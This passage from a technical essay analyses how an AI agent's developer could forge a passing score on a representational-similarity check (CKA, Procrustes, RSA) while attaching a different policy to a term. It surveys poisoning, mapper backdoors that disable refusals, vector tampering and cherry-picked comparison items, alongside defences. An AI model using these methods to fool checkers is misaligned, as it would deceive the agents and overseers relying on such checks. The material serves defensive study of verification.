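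Encryption alone wouldn't pass a structural check, because B's scrambled vectors wouldn't resemble A's. B would also need a decoy set of ordinary vectors for the checker, while using the encrypted ones to decide what counts as sharing. A checker with full access to B's internal states would then find a familiar geometry alongside numbers it couldn't interpret. It might well be suspicious of those numbers, but it couldn't work out B's rule for sharing from them.

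Lampinen and colleagues note that such computation is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that limits of this kind may be part of why real systems end up with simpler and more similar representations. This slowness is a weaker safeguard against a forger, who could encrypt only the decision about one term. In the basic case B wouldn't need encryption, because an ordinary readout is already hidden from the checker and takes no extra time.

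## Training a model to reach a chosen similarity score

In the basic case, B can send the checker any vectors it likes, so it doesn't have to retrain anything. A more careful checker would read the vectors out of B's network while it runs. B's developer would then have to change the network so that its internal vectors produce the desired score while its outputs stay the same. Since 2022 researchers have done something close to this, mostly to find out how far to trust the scores.

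### Moving a few points

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, began with what happens to linear CKA when some points move far from the rest. Take a centred set of vectors, leave a fraction ρ of them in place (the subset S), and push all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original set and the altered one approaches

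ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √D.

D is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the set's principal components. The principal components are perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the variation each accounts for.

The score drops because CKA compares two tables of similarities, and when c is large, the gap between the moved and unmoved items outweighs everything else in the altered table. That table then shows little more than which items moved, so the score depends almost entirely on how well this one split describes the original table.

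Pushing "free copy" away from A's other four terms brings the limit down to 0.19, and pushing "store" away brings it to 0.55. If the push runs along a new third axis, a linear readout can give that axis zero weight and behave exactly as before. A single outlier has a stronger effect in a longer list. With 10,000 items, 100 effective dimensions and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is about 0.001.

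Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect in a nine-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the vectors of one class without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA quickly fell to about zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered vectors with more than 90 percent accuracy. Moving the vector of just one image out of 10,000 also lowered the score, but that vector had to move much further.

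These effects all lower a score, but a forger needs to raise one. The same mechanism can raise it if the same items lie far out in both sets, because both tables then show the same split and CKA approaches 1 however the other items are arranged. B can't move A's vectors, but if A's embeddings already contain a few extreme items, B could score well by matching those and little else. Something similar happens in networks that weren't trained to fake similarity. Davari and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant data points.

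### Choosing the score and keeping the accuracy

Davari and colleagues then trained networks towards scores they had picked in advance. They worked with CKA maps, which are tables M whose entry M[i, j] is the CKA between layers i and j of one network. Their objective has two parts:

L = L_distill + λ Σ ln cosh(M[i, j] − T[i, j]).

The first part penalises any difference between the network's outputs and those of the original network. The second penalises any difference from a target map T. During training, the procedure lowers the weight λ when accuracy on held-out images falls by more than a set tolerance, to keep the outputs close to the original ones. Otherwise it raises λ to put more emphasis on matching T.

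The table gives the accuracy on test images for linear CKA and a common variant, RBF CKA, which replaces the dot product with a similarity that decreases with distance.

| Target for the map | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| First and last layers alike | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers alike | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers different | 85.4% | 84.3% |

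They also used drawings as targets, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. The resulting maps closely resembled the drawings, and accuracy stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 percent. In ResNet-34, a larger network, they made wide versions take on the map of a thin one. Accuracy went from 93.7 to 93.2 percent in the version with five times the width, and from 93.7 to 94.1 percent in the one with four times the width.

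The owner of a network can choose its CKA values and lose only about half a percentage point of accuracy, at least for small image classifiers. It's less clear that B could do the same against A, because every score in these experiments compares two layers of one network, and training can change both. When Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers they had made alike, a group of images from a single class had moved far from everything else. This looks like the shared-outlier effect, which B can't produce on its own when A's vectors stay fixed.

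Unchanged accuracy is also a weak test of unchanged behaviour. A network can lose only half a point of accuracy overall and still change its answers on the few cases that matter to its owner. B's developer would want the policy on free copies to survive retraining, so they would have to include cases that test that policy in the first part of the objective.

A forger's version of the objective would keep B's outputs and replace the map with a comparison to A:

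L = L_distill + λ(1 − CKA(B's vectors, A's vectors)).

None of these studies trained a model to reach a chosen similarity score. The closest is *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady, 2026), which trained networks to recognise imagined movements from EEG recordings of brain activity. It added one minus CKA to the loss to make the representations of different people more alike. The term raised CKA within training batches, but as its weight increased from 0 to 30, the average RSA agreement on held-out people fell from 0.153 to 0.135.

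This is some evidence that a score raised on the training inputs may not carry over to new ones, but it is weak evidence about language models. The networks recognised the movements only about 24 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance, so there was little shared structure to find. Results also varied a lot between random starting points.

### Matching vectors that stay fixed

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, used five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains as fixed targets. For each set, they filled a table of the same size with random numbers, then adjusted the numbers by gradient descent until the table's similarity score with the recordings came close to 1. During this process, they tested whether a simple classifier could recover facts about the monkey's task from the numbers, such as whether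 the animal had to attend to the colour or the motion of a field of dots.

A high score was easy to reach and didn't guarantee that the synthetic data contained these facts. For one set of recordings, CKA came close to 1, but the classifier still did worse on the synthetic data than on the recordings. The score at which the synthetic data became about as informative as the recordings also varied. For angular Procrustes, which rescales the Procrustes distance so that 1 is a perfect match, it was around 0.5 for one set and 0.8 for another. Oddly, the synthetic data was sometimes more informative than the recordings.

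Cloos and colleagues explain the gap by the order in which the optimisation picks up principal components. CKA can get close to 1 on the largest few. Suppose someone replaces component k with random noise of the same variance. Over many items, the score against the original is then about

Σ λᵢ² / Σ λᵢ² for CKA, and Σ λᵢ / Σ λᵢ for normalised Bures similarity,

where the upper sums leave out component k. The second measure is the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance. Squaring the variances makes small components count for very little in CKA.

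Suppose one component holds 5 percent of the variance, about as much as the hard fact held in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, and a second component holds the rest. Scrambling the small component leaves CKA at 0.997, but lowers the Bures score to 0.95 and the angular Procrustes score to 0.80. If the difference between sharing and not sharing lay in that small component, B could have it completely wrong and still pass almost any CKA threshold.

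The experiment shows what properties a set of vectors needs to reach a given score. It doesn't show that a developer can train a working agent to have those vectors and still keep its own policy, because these synthetic tables aren't networks and nothing computes an output from them.

### Language models and unseen inputs

For language models, the evidence comes from work on detecting copied models. The owner compares the hidden states of a suspect model with those of the original, and a thief wants the similarity to be low. *REEF* (2024), which measures this similarity with CKA, includes an early test of evasion. It reports that adding a CKA penalty to ordinary fine-tuning failed to lower the similarity, while training on the penalty alone left a model that could only repeat words such as "and". It concludes that thieves can't evade detection in this way. But the penalty compared the two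 models' logits, not their hidden states, so it pushed the model to change the outputs the thief needed to keep. The test therefore provides little evidence about a model whose hidden vectors change while its outputs don't.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, ran a better test on their own fingerprint, which records how much each layer changes a model's hidden state. Their simulated attacker knew the whole method and fine-tuned two models, of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to make their fingerprints differ from those of the originals. The attacker optimised on 200 questions, and the owner tested with 200 other texts. Similarity fell towards −1, the lowest possible value, on the attacker's questions, but never fell below the threshold of 0.5 on the owner's texts. Optimising harder mostly damaged the model.

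A checker should therefore prefer inputs the reporting agent hasn't seen. It is harder to say how much this protects against a forged match, since Tang and colleagues' attacker was lowering a similarity score. B could also train on a large sample of ordinary text instead of 200 questions, which would probably make a match carry over better to unseen inputs.

B may not need to raise its score much, either. Tang and colleagues compared seven language models from different families, after correcting CKA for a bias described below. The scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69, although none of the models derived from another. To accept honest agents built by different developers, a checker would have to set its threshold near the bottom of that range.

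The bias makes an uncorrected check even easier to pass. Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated sets of random vectors, each with 200 items in 8,192 dimensions, and got a CKA of 0.976. A corrected estimator gave 0.001. In high dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so each item resembles only itself and the two similarity tables look alike. The uncorrected score for random vectors is roughly d/(d + n) for n items in d dimensions, or about 0.86 for fifty terms in 300 dimensions. The Procrustes lookup would also pair the terms correctly, because a rotation can lay one set of nearly perpendicular vectors over another. A's real vectors would have more structure than random ones, which would lower B's score. Still, a checker with a short list of terms should use the corrected estimator and far more items than dimensions.

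### Several measures at once

Vectors tuned to satisfy one similarity measure might fail another, so a checker could use several. Davari and colleagues recommend this and suggest adding Procrustes to CKA.

Later work supports the advice, but only for systems that had not been tuned to score well on similarity measures. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) finds that combining several measures into one recovers known groupings of models and brain areas better than any single measure. *Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models* (2025) reports a similar gain. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) finds that measures that allow less freedom in the alignment are better at telling model families apart.

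Cloos and colleagues tested pairs of similarity measures to find which combinations of scores are possible. They picked a target score for each measure, adjusted the synthetic data to minimise the sum of the two errors, and repeated this over a grid of targets. For the recordings they used, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores. CKA and two common versions of RSA were mostly independent.

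A checker therefore gains very little by adding CKA to a strict Procrustes test, but adding Procrustes or RSA to CKA rules out some partial forgeries. For example, the scrambled component above scores 0.997 on CKA but 0.80 on angular Procrustes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA forces a good Procrustes fit when it is close enough to 1. The two results are compatible because the proof applies to scores very near 1, which honest agents seldom reach.

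If two measures are independent, one score doesn't determine the other, but B can still score high on both. A rotated copy of A's vectors satisfies every measure at once, so if B can get close to such a copy, it doesn't have to trade one score against another. Adding more measures rules out some inexact copies, but an exact rotated copy will still pass.

The extra units from the previous section, which reproduce A's geometry and feed into nothing, show what the stricter tests cost B. Suppose these units start with the same total squared length as B's working units, and B then multiplies them by s. The angular Procrustes score against A is at least

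1 − (2/π) arctan(1/s).

That gives 0.80 for s = 3 and 0.95 for s = 13. As s grows, the distances among B's full vectors become nearly proportional to A's distances, so RSA and neighbour overlap also approach their maximum. At s = 13, the total squared length of B's hidden vectors is 170 times its original value, which would make the network much more sensitive to noise in its readout weights. This increase might make a checker suspicious, but only if they looked at the vector lengths as well as the scores.

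Several measures can also miss the same thing when nobody is aiming at them. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a loss that pushed hidden units to specialise in one digit each. Over 20 runs of each kind, they compared the altered networks and ordinary ones with a common baseline:

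| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes fit | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of unit organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The first three differences weren't statistically significant. The last row uses Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the shapes of two clouds of points. Here each point is a unit, and its position represents which inputs activate it. The specialised networks also relied on more separate pathways for each digit and did slightly worse on heavily blurred images, with 28.2 percent accuracy compared with 31.8 percent. A stronger push began to lower RSA, which fell to 0.897 at the highest setting.

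Both kinds of network classified about 98.5 percent of clear digits correctly, so they agreed about what a "3" is. The experiment changed how the units divide up the work without attaching another meaning to a term. Still, it weakens the case for treating three agreeing scores as three independent pieces of evidence. Adding the fourth measure would help only where the checker can trust the unit activations, and Bertram and colleagues have yet to validate that measure on separate systems with known differences in their circuits.

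*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA and SVCCA, two other established similarity measures, depend only on the representations, as CKA does. Adding measures of this kind therefore cannot reveal a changed readout.

*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) introduces a measure that keeps a few extreme points from dominating the score. It compares each item only with its nearest neighbours and gives every item the same total weight. In a test modelled on Davari and colleagues' shifted groups, the new score settled at a high value as the groups moved apart, while CKA kept falling. On a benchmark of six kinds of test, the measure ranked best for image models, but RBF CKA was clearly best for language models. With this measure, a checker could stop B from scoring well on a handful of outliers, but B could still score well with a copied geometry.

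### One term in a long list

All of these scores describe a whole list of items, but A wants to know about one term, "share". Suppose B's list of 1,000 terms matches A's perfectly except that two terms have swapped vectors. The swap affects about 0.4 percent of the entries in the similarity table. If those entries are of typical size, CKA stays above 0.99, even if the agents' agreement depends only on one of the swapped terms.

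Looking the term up after Procrustes alignment would catch this, because the other 998 terms fix the rotation and B's "share" would land on the wrong word. A forger who wants the lookup to pair "share" with the wrong term needs a different kind of attack that moves a single term to a chosen place and leaves the rest of the vocabulary alone. Davari, Cloos, Bertram and their colleagues worked with whole sets of vectors, so their results don't show how hard that would be.

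## Poisoning the data or the translator so that a term is matched wrongly

Security researchers have moved the embeddings of single words to chosen positions in a model's embedding space by adding text to its training data. Others have altered the learned maps that carry vectors from one model to another, which changes how the receiving model responds without changing either model.

### How added text moves one word

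In the table of counts behind word vectors, the entry C_uv records how often the words u and v appear near each other, with more weight for closer pairs. GloVe, a popular training method, gives each word two vectors, w and c, and adjusts them until

w_u · c_v + b_u + b_v ≈ log C_uv,

where the b terms correct for words that are common everywhere. The embedding of u is the sum w_u + c_u.

Two words can get similar vectors because they often appear near each other or because they appear near the same other words. "Horrible" and "terrible" are close for the second reason. In a GloVe model trained on Wikipedia, "terrible" is one of the three nearest neighbours of "horrible", with a cosine similarity of 0.8, but it ranks only 3,675th when words are ordered by how much more often than chance they occur near "horrible". Two words with identical rows in the co-occurrence table would get nearly the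 same vector even if they never appeared near each other.

Anyone who can add text that uses a word in new contexts can therefore change its row in the table. Suppose the table has only three context words, "partner", "data" and "archive", and each entry is the logarithm of a count, reduced for common words and never below zero. "Share" has the row (3, 1, 0) and "store" has (0, 1, 3), so the cosine between them is 0.1. Someone then adds text in which "share" often appears near "archive", until its row is (3, 1, 3). Its cosine with "store" rises to 0.73, while the other rows barely change. Its cosine with its own old row is also 0.73, because the old sentences are still there. If the attacker could also delete the sentences about partners, the cosine with "store" could rise to 1.

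Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Humpty Dumpty*, turned this principle into an attack with two possible goals. A rank attacker wants a source word s to be among the r nearest neighbours of a target word t, with as little added text as possible. A distance attacker has a fixed budget of text and wants s closer to one set of words, POS, and further from another, NEG. That attacker maximises

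J = (Σ cos(s, t) over POS − Σ cos(s, t) over NEG) / (|POS| + |NEG|).

Retraining to get the cosines for every possible edit would take too long, so Schuster and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts the cosines from the counts alone. For GloVe, they averaged the two kinds of closeness, measured by the normalised table entry for the pair and the cosine between the two rows. Over 250,000 pairs of common words, the formula's correlation with the real cosines was only 0.56. But the attacker doesn't need to predict every cosine, as long as raising the formula's value for one pair reliably raises that pair's cosine. The attack finds a change to the source word's row that needs little added text, converts it into short sequences of words, and adds them to the corpus the victim trains on.

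They tested it on Wikipedia with 100 random pairs from the 100,000 most common words, adding at most 1,250 sequences for each pair. Before the attack, the median source word was about the 192,000th nearest neighbour of its target. Afterwards it was the second nearest, and 72 of the 100 source words were in the top ten. Skip-gram, another popular training method, was harder to attack, with a median rank of 37, or 10 with twice as much added text. The attackers didn't need the victim's whole corpus or exact settings, since an attack planned on a random tenth of Wikipedia with different GloVe settings still reached a median rank of 2. Planning for the wrong training method weakened the attack more, to a median rank of 110 in one direction and 152 in the other.

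Another test is closer to the case of "share" because its words also had an established use. The researchers moved about 65 company names towards place names in vectors trained on tweets. Before the attack, a program that labels names in text recognised 12 of them as companies and mistook 4 for places. After the strongest attack, it recognised 6 as companies and mistook 19 for places. The program's overall accuracy hardly changed, so a general test of it would not have revealed the attack.

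### An invented word with a chosen translation

Schuster and colleagues also made invented English words translate as real words of their choice. For each of 50 real English target words, they planted text in Wikipedia training data to make an invented word its nearest neighbour. They then trained English vectors on the altered data and used 5,000 known word pairs to align them with existing Spanish, German and Italian vectors. A used the same kind of alignment and lookup on B's five terms.

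| Language | Correct translation ranked first | Attack succeeded at first rank | Correct translation in top ten | Attack succeeded in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82% | 72% | 94% | 85% |
| German | 76% | 51% | 92% | 64% |
| Italian | 69% | 58% | 82% | 78% |

The attack's success rates count only the targets that the system translated correctly. Across all targets, the chosen translation ranked first for the invented word about 59 percent of the time in Spanish and about 40 percent in German and Italian.

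The attackers did not alter the foreign vectors or the alignment. Thousands of uncorrupted word pairs still determined the map between languages, so an invented word close to "cat" in English landed close to "gato" in Spanish. Schuster and colleagues expected a more accurate alignment to help the attacker, and Spanish, which had the most accurate one, was the most vulnerable. The lookup that exposes a simple swap of two vectors can't catch a term whose vector really does lie where the attacker wants it.

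Much of the planted text is ungrammatical, but using a language model to filter it out also discards real text. The researchers tested this on two million tweets, using GPT-2 to score how likely each sentence was. A filter strict enough to remove 80 percent of the planted sequences also discarded 20 percent of the real tweets. When they built new sequences from strings of words already in the corpus, removing 80 percent of these would have meant discarding 70 percent of the real tweets. Even after a filter removed the less likely half of the corpus, the median invented word fell only from first to second place among its target's neighbours. Monitoring word counts would not have helped much either, because the translation attacks raised no target word's count by more than 3 percent.

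Filters like these protect a developer against outsiders. They don't help A, because A doesn't see B's training text and B's developer has no reason to filter it.

### Mistranslations in a neural model

These experiments use static vectors, so each word has the same vector in every sentence. Neural translation systems and language models compute a new vector for a word each time it appears, and many more layers lie between that vector and the output. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) showed that a small amount of planted data can still change how such a system treats one phrase.

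In one experiment, researchers trained a German-to-English translator from scratch on about 160,000 sentence pairs, plus some planted pairs that translated the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". They tested it on 36 new sentences containing the German phrase. With more than 30 planted pairs, about one in 5,000 of the training examples, the translator made the intended mistake every time. In a concealed version, the planted pairs could contain "coffee" but not "iced" or "hot", so that nobody could find them by searching for the phrase. This version began to work with more than 50 pairs and succeeded over 40 percent of the time with 150.

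B's developer wouldn't need the concealed version of the attack, because nobody else inspects B's training data. The attack by Wallace and colleagues is also closer to what a forger needs than the one by Schuster and colleagues, because it trains the wrong behaviour directly instead of moving a word's vector and letting behaviour follow.

Such training may still leave a trace in the vectors. In a companion experiment, the researchers planted examples that made a sentiment classifier treat any sentence naming a particular James Bond film as positive. A plot of the classifier's sentence vectors showed that some negative sentences containing the title had moved to the positive side. A checker that compared vectors for whole sentences containing the disputed term might notice this shift. But the researchers retrained the whole classifier, and a developer who changed only the readout would leave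 no such trace.

Wallace and colleagues tried three defences on the sentiment task. Stopping training early weakened the attack but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Ranking the training examples by how unlikely they looked to a language model placed only 18 of the 50 planted examples in the top 9 percent. Ranking them by their distance from misclassified test sentences worked better, but a person would still have to read 1,555 of about 7,000 examples to find 42 of the 50. This last method also requires the defender to know which phrase is affected. A would know that it cares about "share", but it would need B's training data to use the method.

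### Tampering with the map between two agents

Agents usually exchange text, but some recent systems let them exchange internal vectors instead, which saves computation. If the agents run on different models, a learned translator has to convert one model's vectors into a form the other can use, much as vec2vec does for sentence embeddings.

Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested what happens when someone changes only these links. They froze every language model and connected small models in three arrangements, one with two agents and two with three agents. They scored each system's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 100 and measured how often it answered mathematics and science questions correctly. The table gives averages over the three arrangements. The last row also averages over the three attacks.

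| Connection between agents | Harmful compliance | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6.7 | 63.5% | 31.7% |
| Links trained on harmless data | 27.9 | 67.2% | 36.4% |
| Links trained on data with 10% harmful examples | 58.2 | 46.7% | 32.5% |
| Links retrained only on harmful examples | 75.6 | 30.7% | 28.5% |
| Links trained by reward for harmful compliance and useful answers | 76.9 | 71.0% | 33.6% |
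| Attacked links after repair | 4.8 | 67.4% | 33.6% |

Even training on harmless mathematics problems made the systems less safe. In the two-agent system, the probability that the receiving model began its answer with a refusal fell from 0.84 with text to 0.29 with the trained link. This may be because the training rewarded completing tasks but not preserving refusals. Nobody caused this change deliberately, so it resembles an honest mismatch.

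In the deliberate attacks, usefulness was a poor guide to safety. The attacker who rewarded both harmful compliance and useful answers raised compliance to 95.9 in one arrangement, while accuracy rose on both mathematics and science. The models themselves never changed, so a structural check on their vectors would have given the same score before and after every attack.

A checker should therefore fit its own map instead of accepting one from the reporting agent. The kind of map also matters, because a rotation leaves far less room to hide a change of policy than the links in these experiments, which had between 27 and 111 million adjustable parameters in each system.

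Huzaifa and colleagues repaired the links by training them to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones correctly. This worked against all three attacks, but only because the defenders knew which behaviour they wanted to remove. A would need examples of sharing to repair a link the same way.

### A good fit with the wrong conduct

In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a richer exchange. As a language model reads, it stores a "key" vector and a "value" vector for each token in each layer, and it uses this cache when it writes. A mapper can convert one model's cache for use by another, so that the second model can answer without reading the text. Developers fit a mapper by running the same ordinary text through both models and reducing the difference between the converted cache and the second model's own. The logic is close to that of a structural check,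 which also treats a good match on shared inputs as evidence of shared meaning.

The simplest mappers in the study accounted for 77 to 94 percent of the variation in the second model's key vectors, but refusals often failed to carry over. Conversion alone significantly increased the share of harmful requests that the second model answered in 13 of 24 settings, and significantly reduced that share in four others.

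Baser and colleagues then replaced the first model with a publicly available version altered to stop refusing, and left the mapper and the second model unchanged. The share of harmful requests answered rose in all 24 settings, by 16 to 45 percentage points. In one case, the altered model answered 187 requests that the second model would normally refuse. When the second model worked from the converted cache, it answered 123 of them. It still scored 69.4 percent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.2 percent when it read the questions itself. Every mapper reduces accuracy somewhat, so a routine test of ability would not have revealed the substitution.

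The study also separated conversion errors from differences in how the models read. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents, followed only 0.4 percent of them when it read the documents itself, but up to 44.2 percent when a smaller model read them and passed on a converted cache. It also followed 31.9 percent when it used a cache from the undefended model it was built from, with no mapper involved. With that cache, it still scored about as well as usual on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

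This result complicates the argument that conduct depends on the readout. The model that wrote the answers stayed the same, but much of its policy disappeared when the vectors it received changed. A checker with full access could in principle look for such a policy in the vectors. But the two models' vectors were similar enough for one model to use the other's, so the difference that mattered was probably small, and an overall similarity score could easily miss it.

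Someone can also corrupt a mapper while it is being fitted. Baser and colleagues report that poisoned fitting data can plant a backdoor, a hidden response that turns off refusals when a chosen trigger appears. The mapper still passes tests of fit, usefulness and harm. If A accepted such a mapper from B, A could learn little from a good fit on ordinary terms about how the mapper handles "share" in the one context that B's developer cares about.

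Their defences had mixed results:

- **Adding refusals to the fitting data.** This cut the success of the altered first model from 51.6 to about 32 percent, against 20.5 percent when the second model read the requests itself.
- **Moving the converted vectors closer to the second model's own.** An existing method, VReparo, does this. With one pair of models, the altered first model still succeeded on 27 to 56 percent of requests, against 19 percent normally. VReparo's selection rule also left six of eight backdoored mappers uncorrected.
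- **Training a correction to restore the second model's usual replies.** The researchers' own method, HandoffGuard, brought success rates to within 4.5 points of normal on all three pairs of models. An attacker who knew the correction and retrained the first model against it still succeeded 73 to 88 percent of the time.

The successful attack on HandoffGuard is the closest of these experiments to a forged match. Baser and colleagues measured the second model's internal vectors along a direction associated with refusal, scaled so that harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones 1. Harmful test requests normally scored about 0.7. Under the attack they scored 0.71 to 0.81, so by this measure the model still represented them as harmful, and a check on that direction alone would have found nothing wrong. Yet the model complied. The attacker had induced it to start its answers with a phrase such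 as "Sure, here is".

### Altered vectors in transit

An agent that sends vectors can also change them just before sending them. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a team of four agents on the same tasks with and without misleading text, and recorded how the text changed the agents' internal vectors. They then added the typical change to the vectors in runs without the text.

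On school mathematics problems, the team normally got 87 percent right. Altering the cache that one agent passed to the next reduced accuracy to 43 percent, while random changes of the same strength left it at about 88 percent. A direction trained to produce wrong answers reduced accuracy to as low as 3 percent. Most of the damaged runs still gave answers in a valid form, although some of the largest drops in accuracy came with broken output.

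One example looks much like a change in meaning. When asked how much food would fit within a calorie limit, the team normally allowed part of a serving and answered 48 grams. With the altered vectors, it counted only whole servings and answered 0.

Wang and colleagues also tested a detector that relies only on the usual length of the vectors in each layer. For one of the three ways of finding a direction, it caught 85 percent of the weakest changes to both keys and values in the caches, with false alarms on about 5 percent of clean runs. It caught only 5 percent of equally weak changes to vectors inside an agent, which is no better than chance. The detector also needs a record of clean runs, which A would have only if it had observed B before B had any reason to mislead.

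The attack requires access to the agents' internal states, which the researchers describe as a limit on its realism. An outsider would rarely have that access, but B's operator already does. Still, Wang and colleagues mainly measured lost accuracy, whereas B needs to change answers only on the disputed term.

### Planted facts in knowledge graphs

Agents can also store their concepts in a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "company X owns product Y". Programs match entities across two graphs by comparing embeddings computed from each entity's connections, so a false connection can shift an entity's embedding and cause a wrong match, just as planted text can for a word.

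Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack against Cross-lingual Knowledge Graph Alignment*, altered graphs in different languages to make this matching worse. They hid the affected entities in dense regions, where many others lie close by, to make the changes hard to notice. The same crowding could help a forger, because a small movement among close neighbours can change which one is nearest. However, the attack was meant to spoil correct matches, while a forger has to produce a particular wrong one. Others have worked on defences, including Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *Robust Network Alignment via Attack Signal Scaling and Adversarial Perturbation Elimination*.

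More of the research on poisoned graphs concerns a single graph. According to *RAG Safety* (2025), most of it targets graph embeddings, usually to make a system predict missing facts wrongly. The attack in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) is the closest to what a forger would need to do. It first computes where the embeddings of chosen entities should lie, then searches for a limited number of false facts that would move them there. Its objective balances the effect on the targeted questions against the effect on all others, as a forger would have to do to keep a term useful. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021) points out that false facts generally move neighbouring entities too, so a checker could look for these side effects around a suspicious term.

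Research on aligning word vectors across languages also uses the word "adversarial" frequently, but often for a training technique with no hostile party. Similarly, in *Robust Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Word Embedding using Domain Flow Interpolation* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2022), "robust" means that training stays stable for distant languages, not that the alignment resists tampering.

### An agent that controls its own training data

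Most of these attackers tampered with someone else's system. They could only add a little text or change one component, and they had to avoid notice. B's developer can add, delete and rewrite text at will, and can retrain B until it passes a trial comparison against public embeddings.

The developer may not need to move the vector for "share", since changing the readout is enough as long as ordinary text keeps the word near its usual position. Poisoning is useful mainly when B's own usage has pulled the word away, for instance because B's training texts mostly use it for paid transfers. Extra text could then bring the vector back towards A's.

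But that text would also teach B the ordinary meaning. If B uses the same vector when it acts, a better match could make the term less useful for the policy B's developer wants. An outsider who doesn't depend on the model afterwards doesn't have this problem.

The conflict is milder than it looks, because a lookup only finds the nearest term. Suppose B's usage puts "share" exactly on "sell" in A's coordinates, 37 degrees from A's "share". If the vocabulary is long and its other terms hold the rotation in place, the lookup switches to "share" once B's vector has moved slightly more than 18 degrees toward A's "share". The developer can stop there, about halfway, where the vector has a cosine of 0.95 with both meanings. A checker that also required a high cosine with A's "share" would force B to move the vector further.

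Alternatively, B's developer could leave the working term unchanged and add an invented one for the check. In one of Schuster and colleagues' experiments, an average of 661 added sequences made an invented word the nearest neighbour of its target in 17 of 18 cases. B's model doesn't use the invented term for anything else, so the extra text can't disrupt an existing use. Once the lookup has paired the term with A's "share", B receives A's requests under a term to which the developer can attach any rule. A checker who could see how often B used the term in its ordinary work would probably find the match odd.

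Language models make the comparison harder for both the checker and B, because they give "share" a different vector in every sentence. The checker could average these vectors, but a few unusual sentences would hardly affect the average, so B's vectors could match A's on average and still differ in sentences about free copies. If the checker compared sentences one by one, B would need to match A in many more of them.

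A forger needs a term that passes the lookup but has a different policy attached to it, and no experiment described here combined the two. Schuster and colleagues produced false matches for invented words, and Wallace and colleagues trained one wrong behaviour with a few dozen examples. B's developer could plausibly do both in the same model, but no one has tested whether the term would still match after the second round of training.

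## Choosing what the checker sees

B's developer can also leave the model and its training data alone and control the comparison instead. If the checker allows it, the developer can choose:

- which items to report
- which layer of the network the vectors come from
- which reference items line up the two spaces
- which model the vectors come from, including a stand-in that never makes a decision

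A developer can choose the items, layers or reference items without reporting a false vector. These choices matter most when B's real vectors would fail a full comparison.

### Leaving out one term

Suppose B learned "share" mostly from texts about paid transfers, so that in A's coordinates B's vector for "share" is the same as A's vector for "sell". B's other four vectors match A's. When the agents compare all five terms, the best-fitting rotation turns B's vectors by about 7 degrees. B's "share" then has a cosine of 0.99 with A's "sell" and 0.87 with A's "share". The lookup therefore returns "sell", and A can tell that something is wrong.

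If B gets A to drop "sell" from the list, the best rotation changes to about 9 degrees. B's "share" then has a cosine of 0.88 with A's "share" and only 0.47 with "store", the next closest term, so the lookup pairs "share" with "share". B gets this result without moving the vector, whereas poisoning would have had to move it about halfway towards A's "share".

A can easily block this trick by using the agreed list only to fit the rotation, then looking up B's "share" in its own full vocabulary. That vocabulary still includes "sell", which has a cosine of 0.99 with B's "share".

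Adding terms can also help B. *Dogs aren't Cars* points out that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual items. When the items span many categories, agreement about categories dominates the score. In the paper's tests on vision models, the models with the least capacity aligned most closely under CKA.

The effect can be large. Suppose half the variance in each agent's vectors separates ten equally distinct categories, and the other half separates items within each category and is spread evenly over 100 dimensions. If the agents agree completely about the categories and not at all about the items within them, their CKA over a long list is still about 0.92. B could therefore get a high score by proposing a list that covers medicine, sport and cooking, topics that any competent model keeps apart. "Share", "sell" and "free copy" would probably all fall into one category,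 where a disagreement hardly affects the score.

### Birds, bicycles and a single pixel

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, give a simple example of how much depends on the choice of items. They imagine a population of birds, bicycles, dogs and aeroplanes, each described by two numbers. In one system, the similarity of two items depends on the straight-line distance between them, while in another it depends only on the angle between them, as seen from the origin.

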